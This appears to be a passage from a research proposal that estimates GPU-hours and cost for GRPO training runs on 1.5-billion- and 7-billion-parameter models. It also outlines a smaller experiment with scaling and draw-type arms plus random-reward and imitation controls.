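Park and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,635 steps in about 8 hours on four H100 GPUs, or about 32 GPU-hours. At that rate, a 320-step run would take about 6.3 GPU-hours. The 130 runs (60 main runs, 50 with other draws and group sizes, and 20 controls) would take about 810 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $2,400, excluding testing, failed pilots and running the reward model.

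Larger models would cost far more to train. Weng and colleagues used about 672 GPU-hours on H800s, a related chip, to train a 7-billion-parameter model for about 800 steps with much longer answers. At that rate, 130 runs of 320 steps would take about 35,000 GPU-hours, or $105,000 at the same assumed price. Their figure excludes the GPUs that computed the rewards.

A smaller version could test scaling alone on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with exact payoffs, gambles only and groups of 16. Four arms would cross scaling (on or off) with the type of draw (shared or independent), and two more would be the random-reward and imitation controls. The 30 runs would take about 190 GPU-hours and cost roughly $560. The model should learn to follow win frequency in the arm with scaling and a shared draw, and expected value in the other three GRPO arms. Adding the two reward-model arms for gambles would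 bring the total to 40 runs and about $750, plus the cost of scoring the answers.
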